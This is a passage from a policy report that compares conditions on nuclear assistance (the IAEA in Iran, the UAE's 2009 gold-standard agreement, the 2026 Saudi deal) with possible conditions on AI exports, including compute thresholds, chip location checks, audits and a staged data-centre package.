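This was firm enforcement by the standards of aid donors. Powerful governments saw Iran's programme as a threat to themselves, and the Board could suspend projects without any company losing a large sale. The Board also kept the projects that mainly helped patients and farmers, which avoided much of the Samaritan's dilemma.

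Even so, Iran went on enriching uranium. The suspended projects were worth far less to its government than the nuclear programme, so losing them could not have changed its mind. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on the programme and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol, but this followed years of much heavier economic sanctions. Soon afterwards it asked the IAEA to renew its assistance. Suspending the projects did stop the IAEA from contributing to work it distrusted, which is a reasonable aim even when a cut-off will not change the recipient's policy.

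### Medical projects, fuel-cycle projects and general-purpose chips

A nuclear supplier can considerably reduce the risk of proliferation by choosing what to supply. Help with radiotherapy or pest control brings a country hardly any closer to a bomb, but help with enrichment brings it much closer. A supplier could therefore offer help with radiotherapy and pest control freely, even to a government it distrusted, and attach strict conditions to help with enrichment. AI assistance allows a similar distinction in some cases.

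| Nuclear assistance | Closest form of AI assistance | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy or pest control | A diagnostic or farming tool that runs as an online service | A general model behind the tool may also answer harmful requests |
| Training in nuclear engineering | Training in how to build and adapt models | The skills have far more ordinary uses, so refusing to teach them costs more |
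| A reactor that needs imported fuel | A data centre that needs imported chips | Chips keep working for years without new deliveries |
| Help with enrichment or reprocessing | The weights of a highly capable model | Anyone who obtains the weights can copy them at almost no cost |

The distinction works best for narrow applications. A supplier that hosts a chest X-ray tool on its own servers can limit how people use it and switch it off. The supplier gives away little that a criminal or a hostile intelligence service could use. Weather warnings and speech recognition for farmers are similar, and a supplier gains little security by withholding them from a country with poor port security.

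General-purpose compute is harder to classify. An operator can switch a cluster of chips from analysing medical images to helping someone plan cyberattacks within hours, just by loading different software. A reactor's owner can't convert it to another purpose as quickly or discreetly. A recipient that describes its data centre as a health project tells the supplier about its present plans, but it can still use the centre for something else later.

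The American chip rule of November 2026 is nevertheless meant to sort computing by use, exempting computing that only recommends products or content. That exemption depends on somebody knowing what the chips are doing. A safeguards inspector can weigh uranium and compare the result with the records, but an inspector in a data centre cannot tell what the chips computed last month by counting them. The operator's logs might show it, if the operator kept them honestly and let the inspector read them.

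A cluster's size is a better guide to its risk than its stated purpose, since a small cluster cannot train a frontier model whatever software it runs. A supplier could treat small clusters much as the IAEA treats medical projects and keep its strictest conditions for large ones. This would address the risk of dangerous training runs, but not fraud or cyberattacks, for which a small cluster and a downloaded model may be enough.

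Assistance with AI safety can itself add to the risk. To check whether a model will help someone attack a power grid, testers have to learn how to get past its safeguards, and regulators who are trained to do this could later use the skill for another employer. The supplier could teach most regulators to run standard tests and read the results, and teach the most dangerous techniques only to a few people whose later work it can follow. The IAEA's experience suggests that the supplier would need details of what each course teaches, not just its title.

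## Giving up a capability for access: the UAE nuclear agreement

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates made a binding promise to the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess nuclear fuel, in return for access to American nuclear technology. This went beyond the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows its members to do both under inspection. The UAE has kept the promise, but only Taiwan has accepted the same terms since. In July 2026 the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not include those terms.

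Both processes can also produce material for a bomb. Most reactors need uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 percent.

### What US law requires and what the UAE added

US law sets nine conditions for a 123 agreement, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that opposes the Saudi deal. The partner must keep American nuclear material under safeguards permanently, protect it from theft and use none of it for weapons. It needs American consent before transferring, enriching or reprocessing the material. If it breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied. Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review an agreement, which then takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto.

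Most of these conditions, like a security condition, apply only to American material and equipment. A partner could meet them all and still enrich its own uranium in a plant it built itself, as long as it admitted IAEA inspectors.

The UAE agreed to close this gap. It had announced in March 2008 that it would buy nuclear fuel abroad instead of making it. The UAE and the United States signed a first version of the agreement in January 2009, then reopened it, mainly to make that policy legally binding. They signed the new text in May, and it entered into force on 17 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*. Article 7, printed in the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), provides that the UAE "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities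 within its territory" and bans any activity there related to enrichment or reprocessing.

The ban in Article 7 would cover a plant whether its machines were American, Russian or home-made. The article is closer to a safety commitment than to a security condition because it limits the dangerous activity regardless of who supplied the equipment.

The UAE also had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports, which no earlier 123 agreement had required. If the UAE breaks Article 7, the United States can stop cooperating, take back what it supplied, paying fair market value, and terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice. The agreement runs for 30 years, until 2039, but the Article 7 ban stays in force after that for as long as usable American-supplied material or equipment remains in the country.

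### Why the UAE agreed

The UAE gave up little by making the promise. It had no enrichment plant to close and no engineers whose jobs depended on one, and it could buy fuel from several countries. The United States agreed to "endeavor" to keep the fuel supply reliable. It also gave the UAE advance permission to send used fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, which eased the problem of waste.

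In exchange, the UAE would get "access to significant capabilities and experience", its foreign minister said in the UAE Embassy's *The United Arab Emirates and the United States Sign Bilateral Agreement*. It also needed goodwill in Congress, where members remembered that smugglers had moved nuclear equipment through Dubai. Van Diepen told senators in *Testimony of Mr. Vann Van Diepen* that the UAE had made a "principled decision", which may be true, but self-interest would have led it to the same choice.

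The UAE announced its policy a year before it signed the agreement, so the United States can't claim to have persuaded it not to enrich. The policy itself fits Gunning's second outcome, a reform that would have happened anyway. The agreement made the policy harder to reverse by turning it into a legal obligation, which a later government cannot drop by publishing a new white paper. It is hard to say how much that matters while the UAE shows no wish to enrich.

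### A South Korean reactor

Ten days after the agreement took effect, the UAE ordered four reactors from a South Korean consortium for about $20 billion. American officials had wanted the order to go to US companies. In July 2009 testimony, published by the Acronym Institute, the US government said it expected the UAE to give American technology "strong consideration".

The agreement was still useful to the UAE. The Korean design was based on an American one and used American parts, so the UAE would probably have needed a 123 agreement even to buy from Korea. The agreement also did not require the UAE to buy American, so the UAE could compare bids from several countries.

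The United States got the binding promise, a precedent and some smaller contracts. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the U.S. and the U.A.E* (2012), a promotional brochure that treats the reactor order as still open, names three American companies that already had work in the programme. The United States kept to the agreement after its companies lost the main sale, which is some evidence that it valued the promise for its own sake. It had also agreed in the text not to withhold its consent to nuclear activities to gain commercial advantage.

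### If a neighbour gets better terms

By signing first, the UAE took the risk that a neighbour would hold out and get the same technology without giving anything up. A clause modelled on the 1981 US agreement with Egypt offers some protection. In it, the United States confirms that the UAE's terms "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and then for consultations on "the possibility of amending this Agreement".

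Under this clause, the UAE would not receive the better terms automatically, because any amendment needs the consent of both governments. *Trump Risks Aiding and Abetting a Nuclear Arms Race*, by the American advocacy group JINSA, calls the clause "most-favored-nation status", a phrase that suggests otherwise. The right to terminate the agreement over a breach covers the articles on subjects such as enrichment and safeguards, but not this clause. If the United States refused to amend the agreement, the UAE could complain that the United States had broken its word, but Article 7 would still bind the UAE.

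### Who else accepted the gold standard

On the day of the signing in May 2009, the UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009) described the country's approach as a "new global gold standard". The Obama administration then tried to get similar promises from other countries.

Taiwan, which depends on the United States for its defence, also accepted the gold standard. But *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe, 2017) reports that Washington had difficulty persuading Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia. Vietnam got a 123 agreement in 2014 with only a non-binding statement that it intended to buy its fuel abroad. Jordan, which has uranium deposits, would not give up enrichment, and its talks stalled. South Korea's agreement set up a joint commission that could approve enrichment to below 20 percent, and the United States has since become more open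 to the idea. Of the 26 agreements in force in September 2026, only those with the UAE and Taiwan met the gold standard, according to *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026).

Many more countries have accepted inspection of their nuclear activities than have agreed to give one up. Menton points out that Argentina and Brazil are the only American nuclear partners without an Additional Protocol, and they have a regional inspection system of their own. Worldwide, 144 states have ratified an Additional Protocol. Governments evidently find it much easier to accept inspection than to give up the activity.

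### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The United States and Saudi Arabia negotiated for more than a decade, largely because the Saudis refused to give up enrichment or accept the Additional Protocol. In November 2025 the two governments declared the negotiations complete, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced the signing on 22 July 2026.

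The next day President Trump wrote that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE and others recognised Israel. The text of the agreement contains no such condition. The administration sent the agreement to Congress with a letter dated 24 August, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported the submission two days later. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, gives the date as 24 July, apparently by mistake. On 3 December, AGSI expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and could still obstruct the agreement from January, for example through the budget.

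The table compares the two agreements, using the 2009 text and the Arms Control Association's reading of the Saudi documents.

| | UAE, 2009 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned | Possible if both governments agree after a two-year joint study, to 5 percent at first and up to 20 percent after another study |
| Reprocessing | Banned | No promise to give it up |
| Inspections beyond the NPT minimum | Additional Protocol, covering the whole country | Bilateral agreement, covering sites where the two countries cooperate |
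| Choice of supplier | Free | "Qualified suppliers", mainly American |
| Length | 30 years | 30 years |

In 2009 the United States obtained the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, but American companies did not win the reactor contract. In 2026 the United States gave up that kind of promise while trying to secure a reactor sale. Even so, a sale is uncertain. Supporters of the nuclear agreement that the United States and India completed in 2008 also predicted sales, but American companies have sold no reactors to India since.

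Supporters of the Saudi agreement argue that Saudi Arabia would otherwise have bought from China or Russia, which ask for fewer assurances. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* notes that the Saudis had long said the same. This was believable for reactors, because Saudi Arabia had already asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid. It was much less believable for enrichment, because neither Russia nor China had supplied the kingdom with enrichment technology, and Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for a reactor's whole life. The United States could therefore probably have held out longer on enrichment than on the other terms, though it might have lost the reactor contract as a result.

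The joint study may yet advise against enrichment. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, saw no reason to bring it to Saudi Arabia soon, since the country didn't "even have a nuclear reactor yet". But if the study does not support an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another supplier after ten years, according to a press report cited by the Arms Control Association, though two confidential letters may settle the point.

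### Whether the UAE can reopen its deal

Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE will have a good case for invoking its clause. Saudi Arabia is a non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East, it has not renounced enrichment, and it does not have to accept the Additional Protocol. The United States could reply that it has not approved any enrichment, and that Saudi Arabia accepted limits on its choice of supplier that the UAE never accepted. This reply is weaker on inspections, because the difference there takes effect at once.

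The UAE might not learn all of a neighbour's terms, because the United States has to disclose them only as far as American law and its agreements with that neighbour permit. The United States might therefore withhold the two confidential letters.

*The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the American foreign-policy institute FPRI, argues that the deal casts doubt on how long other countries' promises not to enrich uranium will last. The UAE has practical reasons to keep its promise. Its reactors already run on imported fuel, and an enrichment plant would be expensive and would alarm its neighbours. But the UAE may still resent having stricter terms than Saudi Arabia, which refused them for over a decade, and it could offer to drop the matter in return for something it wants more, such as easier access to AI chips.

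### Offers before the capability exists

The difficulty of spreading the gold standard led Volpe to argue that the United States could no longer rely on denying technology, because France, Russia and eventually China would sell it, and punishing allies would hurt US interests. He proposed instead "buying out" allies' interest in enrichment and reprocessing with political, economic and military help. He argued that such offers would probably work only at the earliest stage, before a country had built something difficult or expensive to trade away. He expected them to fail with mature programmes such as those of Japan and South Korea but saw promise in Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

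The earlier bargaining example shows why timing matters. In that example, the assistance is worth 100, half of it is still to come, and the supplier detects four breaches in five. Suppose that a country loses 5 by giving up enrichment before it builds a plant and 40 by giving it up afterwards, when it has staff, debts and a lobby to consider. A promise made before construction holds if the chance that the supplier cuts off assistance after detecting a breach is at least one in eight, while a promise made afterwards holds only if a cut-off is certain.

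However, a supplier that buys promises early pays many countries that would never have built a plant. If only one country in ten would have built one, the supplier has to spend at least 50 on ten early promises, compared with 40 to compensate that one country later. Waiting is cheaper only if the late promise holds and no other country starts building in the hope of being paid to stop. Volpe acknowledges this second danger, which economists call moral hazard. He also expected the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, to strongly resist legally binding promises.

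Saudi Arabia has since been a difficult case for the argument. It had no reactor or enrichment plant in 2026, yet it would not make the promise. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had said in 2018 that his country would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran built a bomb. A government that wants to keep that option open can place a high value on a plant it doesn't have. Volpe could answer that the United States never offered a large enough package. He had also advised negotiators to be flexible, and Volpe and Miller (2018), in *Geostrategic Nuclear Exports*, doubted that a gold standard agreement was the best way to restore American influence in Saudi Arabia.

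### What a country could give up in AI

The nearest AI equivalent of Article 7 would be a promise not to train models using more than a stated amount of compute. A government might ban training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the level at which the diffusion rule began to control model weights. In return, the supplier could guarantee access to its best models, much as the United States agreed to help the UAE obtain fuel.

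Inspectors who knew how many chips each data centre held could ignore most sites, because the smaller ones would take too long to complete a large training run. As a rough estimate, an Nvidia H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations needs about 2.9 million chip-days. That would take two months on 49,000 chips, the diffusion rule's default national cap, and more than ten years on 750.

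A promise not to train frontier models would require almost no sacrifice from most developing countries today, and it would not change what they do now. Volpe's argument implies that this is the time to ask for it, at least from countries with the cheap power and capital to host very large clusters later. The UAE has already passed that stage in AI. Its researchers have released their own large language models, called Falcon, since 2023, so it would want far more for giving up frontier training than it did for giving up enrichment.

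A country could instead agree to host large clusters only under inspection. This is closer to the Additional Protocol than to the gold standard, and the nuclear record suggests that many more governments would accept it. Such an agreement should avoid the limits of the Saudi one, whose extra inspections apply only where the kingdom cooperates with the United States and appear to give the IAEA no right to visit undeclared sites. If AI inspectors could enter only the data centres with American chips, a customer could evade them by renting Chinese chips elsewhere in the country.

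### Where the parallel fails

Enrichment is a distinct physical process that needs specialised machines, so a treaty can ban it by name. AI training has no such boundary, because a developer can improve a downloaded open model with a small fraction of the compute that went into the original, or use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. The two governments would have to decide whether to count the compute used for each step, and a developer could design its work to get around their decision.

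Geography also constrains AI development less than it constrains uranium enrichment. Article 7 covers only the UAE's own territory, which is enough because the country would find it hard to enrich uranium anywhere else. An AI company, by contrast, can train a model on chips rented in another country and bring the weights home on a few hard drives.

A compute threshold also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Uranium enrichment differs in this respect, since the physics of uranium will be the same in 2039 as in 2009. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, and the ban would no longer cover it. The governments could let a joint committee lower the threshold, but then the recipient would be giving up an unknown amount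 of its future industry. If they tied the threshold to the largest training runs elsewhere, the recipient would be promising to stay behind permanently.

Fuel is also easier to replace than an AI model. A reactor operator can buy equivalent fuel from several countries and store it. A government that depends on a foreign company's model may find no other that works as well in its own language, and an export-control order can end its access immediately. Open models reduce this risk, but they may be less capable than the best closed ones.

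A promise not to train frontier models, even if a country kept it perfectly, would probably improve safety less than Article 7 does. A country cannot build a nuclear weapon without enriched uranium or plutonium, so a ban on making either blocks the main route to one, whereas a ban on frontier training would not stop anyone from misusing a model trained elsewhere.

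## Designing conditions for AI assistance

A condition on AI assistance is enforceable only if someone can detect a breach and the supplier still has something to withdraw. In 2026, inspectors can check fairly easily whether chips are where they should be, but they have no comparable way to discover an AI failure that a ministry concealed. A supplier can end cloud access within a day but cannot take back training it has already provided. It must therefore tie each duty to assistance it can still withhold when a breach is discovered.

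### Which breaches an outsider can detect

The text of a law is the easiest thing to check, but it doesn't show whether officials apply the law. An auditor should therefore also ask for the budget and staff list of the office responsible.

Chips are nearly as easy to check. The supplier's export officials, or an auditor they trust, can visit a data centre and compare serial numbers with the delivery records. Between visits, they can check a chip's location remotely by having a trusted server send it a coded challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, and replies to several servers narrow the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 tools for checking and enforcing rules on compute, cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost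 less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia has already built location checks into its Blackwell chips, according to IFP, an American think tank.

These checks cover only the chips the supplier knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using satellite and infrared images, documents from companies that equip data centres, and whistleblowers to find undeclared clusters.

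An auditor needs access to the building, the network and the staff-vetting files to judge a site's security. IFP would let BIS, the American export-control agency, inspect facilities and see records at any time. An audit can reveal an unlocked door or an outdated server, but the most serious breach, the theft of a model's weights, may go unnoticed because a thief who copies them leaves the original in place.

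Customer checks are harder to verify because the data centre's operator carries them out. An inspector can only take a sample of the operator's files and compare it with company registers and payment records. A customer can also split a large job among several operators so that no single operator sees all of it.

Cloud companies already have good evidence of large training runs. They record chip-hours, power and network traffic for billing, and can use these records to spot a large run without reading the customer's code. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on such measurements have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that researchers had not tested these classifiers against anyone trying to fool them. It proposes giving inspectors temporary access to code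 so that they can build better classifiers, but this would be a lot to ask of companies that need to protect their secrets. Tamper-resistant counters inside the chips might provide conclusive evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that these would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

Pre-release testing leaves a record, and a regulator or outside laboratory can repeat the tests if it has the same version of the model that the hospital uses. IFP proposes a "Sovereign Evaluations Toolkit", hardware and software that a country could use to test American models for general dangers and for compliance with its own laws. Confidential computing, a chip feature that protects data during processing, would let the country run a closed model on its own premises without seeing the weights. Ansari is more cautious about this feature. In the systems he reviewed,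 it did not yet work across several chips at once, and the largest models need many chips.

Incident reporting is the hardest duty to check because a breach is a failure to report. Auditors would have to look for unreported incidents themselves, as they would for an AI scorecard, and hospital staff would need legal protection to talk to them.

The duties that outsiders can check most easily are thus mainly security conditions, which gives suppliers a further reason to leave safety commitments out.

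### What the supplier can take back

IFP prefers American-run cloud services to chip sales for countries that are not close US allies. A cloud provider can check customers, keep basic usage records and revoke access, whereas a chip seller can no longer see or control the chips once they cross the border. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) also notes that a supplier can adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needed.

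Many governments dislike depending on a service that a foreign company can switch off. As a compromise, IFP proposes putting the American-run data centre inside the recipient's borders, where local data laws apply. Only 33 countries hosted any public cloud capacity for AI in mid-2025, so this would be a gain for most. The recipient would still depend on the American operator, so the threat of losing the service could still be used to enforce a condition.

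A government can refuse an export licence quickly too, but the refusal stops only chips that have not yet arrived. If the supplier withholds support for installed chips, the recipient may not feel the loss for months or years. Engineers have proposed chips that would fall to 1 percent of their normal performance unless a digital licence is regularly renewed. Ansari considers that remote disabling needs further technical research and is politically speculative, because many governments would refuse to let a foreign power switch off their data centres.

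A supplier can provide a model over the internet or hand over a copy of its weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers both options for countries that join an American-led AI project, and notes that running the model in several countries could be faster and more efficient. But the supplier cannot take back a usable copy, just as it cannot take back training or openly published weights.

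The table combines the two questions. Each cell states when the supplier could use that form of assistance to enforce the duty.

| Condition | How visible is a breach? | Cloud access | Chips | Training and open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic law | Text yes, enforcement partly | Before access begins | Before the first delivery | Before a course begins |
| Chip count and location | Yes | Not needed, as the provider keeps the chips | Before each further delivery | Not applicable |
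| Site security | Mostly, except for copied weights | Provider's own duty | Before the first delivery, then through support | Not applicable |
| Customer checks | Partly | At any time | Before further deliveries, then through support | No leverage |
| Reports of large training runs | Yes in a cooperative cloud, poorly elsewhere | At any time | Weak once the chips are running | No leverage |
| Pre-release testing | Yes, with access to the model | At any time | Before further deliveries | No leverage |
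| Incident reporting | Poorly | At any time | Before further deliveries | No leverage |

Cloud access best suits duties that a government must perform every year, because the supplier also provides access continuously. A supplier that wants incident reports for five years should spread cloud credit over the same five years.

### Proposals for exports and for benefit sharing

American think tanks broadly agree that AI exports need security conditions, but they disagree about which countries should come first. *American AI Exports Program* (2025), a submission to the Commerce Department by the Washington security think tank FDD, favours close allies and countries with a "strong track record of adhering to U.S. economic security practices". Officials would examine how a country monitors hostile investment, enforces export controls and protects university research, including by screening student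 visas. Few lower-income countries could pass such a review, so the policy would protect American technology largely by sending it to other countries.

CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) proposes concentrating public money on "swing markets", where private firms may invest less than American strategic interests justify. Each company's safeguards would depend on its place in the supply chain, so a chip exporter would presumably have heavier duties than an app developer. IFP also favours contested countries, such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, but would vary the terms with the risk. Small exports would face few restrictions, while packages that give a country direct access to a lot of advanced compute would require a security plan, records, audits and limits on resale. Known smuggling hubs might also need location checks.

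The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* would require location checks for every package that contains controlled chips, and would add customer checks at data centres with the computing power of 1,000 H100s or more.

Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a more explicit exchange. American companies would offer countries such as Kenya and Nigeria data centres linked to public services, and the governments would make "narrow but meaningful commitments" in return. These include aligning their export controls with American ones, meeting security standards and removing Chinese networking equipment from sensitive systems. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues more generally for combining the two policies. The United States would use finance, training and trade agreements to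 make its AI the default in important markets, while enforcing strong security standards.

The commitments in these proposals protect American technology and weaken China's position. IFP's testing toolkit could also make AI safer, but it would be an optional service for buyers. IFP mentions incident reporting only as part of a data centre's security plan.

Writers on benefit sharing start from the dangers of AI itself. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies form a club whose members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keeping advanced chips and high-risk models from non-members. A central organisation would set the standards and inspect compliance, and members would also review one another. A government that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier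 hardware and software.

This plan avoids the double standard in American export policy because suppliers would have to regulate their own companies, but it also depends on suppliers accepting those duties. O'Keefe wanted recipients "in the driver's seat" when members decided which benefits to share, partly because China might offer technology on looser terms. He saw a danger that a recipient would take the chips or weights and then leave the club. Of the possible benefits he lists, subsidised access to hosted models would reduce that danger, but cash would not.

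Dennis and colleagues warn that the supplier may also breach the agreement. If it withdraws benefits that the recipient has planned around, the recipient may end up more dependent and vulnerable than before. They see access to AI as a way to overcome a collective action problem, in which every country gains from common safety standards but each has a reason to ignore them.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses a proposal to enforce such standards through trade. An international organisation would certify countries that met them, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. A developing country could hardly avoid the standards by changing supplier if both the United States and China joined, but if only one did, the other could sell to uncertified countries. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025)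 combine sharing money and technology with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, and also ask what developing countries need in place to take part.

O'Keefe's first commitment would change little in a country without frontier developers. A contract for a particular assistance package can instead require customer checks at data centres and tests of the models that local hospitals use.

### A small data centre, cloud credit and training

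A hypothetical lower-income country wants AI for its clinics and government offices. A supplier offers it a data centre with 500 H100 chips, five years of cloud credit, and training for 60 officials and engineers. The offer is deliberately modest because larger projects can stall. Microsoft and G42 announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya in May 2024, but construction had reportedly not begun by September 2025, partly for lack of commercial demand, according to IFP.

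The small size also makes one duty unnecessary. A training run of 10^26 operations would take 500 H100s about 16 years, so the contract need not regulate frontier training. It asks the government to do four things:

- keep the chips at the site, secure it and admit inspectors
- identify every customer who rents more than 50 chips for over a week
- test medical models in local languages before clinics use them, whoever made the models
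- report serious AI incidents to a national office within 15 days, for sharing with the supplier and other governments

| Stage | What the country receives | What it must do first |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Training and the first cloud credit | Publish the contract and name the office that will receive incident reports |
| Start of year 2 | 200 chips | Put the reporting and customer rules into law, staff the office and pass a site security audit |
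| Start of year 3 | 300 more chips | Account for the first 200 and pass an audit of customer files, model tests and incident reports |
| Years 3–5 | Cloud credit, software support and spare parts | Pass the same audit every year |

The supplier provides training first because it cannot take training back, and because the country needs trained staff to meet the later conditions. The supplier also pays for the testing laboratory.

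Both governments choose the auditor and see the same results, including the location data. Otherwise, poorer countries could end up with a system they can use but cannot govern, a risk *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns of with hardware-based checks. With eight chips per server, the site has 63 servers, few enough for an inspector to check every serial number in one visit. The auditor also repeats a sample of the medical tests on the versions clinics are using, and looks for incidents missing from the register.

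The response depends on the type of breach. If tests or reports are missing, the government has 60 days to supply them, with technical help if it asks. The supplier withholds the next instalment of chips or credit until the auditor confirms the correction. If the government misses the deadline, the supplier gives that instalment to another country in the programme. If chips have disappeared, the supplier stops deliveries and support at once, and a panel appointed by both sides hears the case within 30 days. Cloud credit for clinics is held in a separate account and continues throughout, so that a ministry's breach does not harm patients.

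In the units of the earlier bargaining example, suppose the whole package is worth 100 to the government and the four duties cost it 2 a year. The second delivery of chips is worth 25, and the credit and support that the supplier can withdraw are worth 8 a year. The auditor detects four in five breaches. Just before the second delivery, with three years left, the government has 49 to lose and its remaining duties will cost 6. It will comply if it thinks the chance of a cut-off after detection is at least about 15 percent. After the delivery, it has only 24 to lose, and the required chance rises to about 31 percent. That threshold then stays the same until the final year, because the remaining benefits and costs shrink in proportion.

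This calculation applies to a government that weighs its own gains and losses. A corrupt official who sold the chips abroad would keep the money, while the public lost the credit and support. Cutting off the country would do little to deter him, so the law that the government passes before the first delivery should make the sale a crime. Dividing the chips into two batches limits how many he could steal before the first full count.

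### If the supplier wants the sale more than compliance

One objection is that the supplier will overlook a breach to protect its market share. The America First Policy Institute notes that the Trump administration removed many of the security requirements for exports to Gulf countries, and that the Commerce Department withdrew a proposed licensing framework that would have considered agreements between governments. Cloud services may make leniency more tempting, because a provider that revokes access loses the customer's continuing payments. IFP likes cloud services partly because of those payments, which it describes as "stickiness".

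The package addresses this mainly by making delay the automatic response. The chips do not ship until the auditor has confirmed compliance, so nobody in the supplier's government has to decide to punish the recipient. An exporter that waits two months for missing test results still makes the sale, so it has less reason to lobby for a waiver than if the whole contract were at risk. Giving forfeited credit to another country also protects the provider's revenue.

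Under these arrangements, a supplier's government that is determined to ignore a breach could still order delivery despite a failed audit. Because the contract and the audits are public, legislators and competitors would at least know about the exception. A government that cared more about the market than about its reputation might make the exception anyway.

China has little to offer buyers who want large data centres, which weakens the other objection to strict terms, that they will send the buyer to China. IFP cites estimates that Chinese factories made between 200,000 and 805,000 AI chips in 2025, far fewer than China itself needed, and that American companies supplied most of the roughly 11 million made that year. CNAS credits American and allied export controls with limiting China's capacity to export, and warns that selling China chips such as Nvidia's H200 on a large scale would make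 it easier for China to export its own. Such sales could therefore weaken the leverage the United States needs to set conditions on its assistance.

A package of 500 chips is a harder case, because it is small enough for a Chinese company to match. Huawei and iFlytek advertise a ready-made 16-chip AI machine in nearly 70 countries, although IFP could not establish whether they had sold any outside China. About 31 of these machines would match the package's chip count, though not necessarily its computing power. Competition is already strong for models. CNAS reports that open Chinese models outperform American models in many languages, including less widely spoken ones.

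The supplier can respond by keeping the terms easy to meet and letting the government choose its models. The package's testing duty applies to Chinese and American models alike, so a ministry that prefers a Chinese model can still accept the chips. The four duties cost the government 10 over five years, leaving it a net benefit of 90 if it complies, so a rival would have to offer more than 90 without conditions. If the supplier also demanded the removal of Chinese networking equipment, as Carnegie Endowment suggests for sensitive systems, and this cost the government another 20, a rival offer worth just over 70 would be enough. The supplier might then lose the sale, along with the tests and incident reports, over a condition that doesn't make the clinics' models safer.
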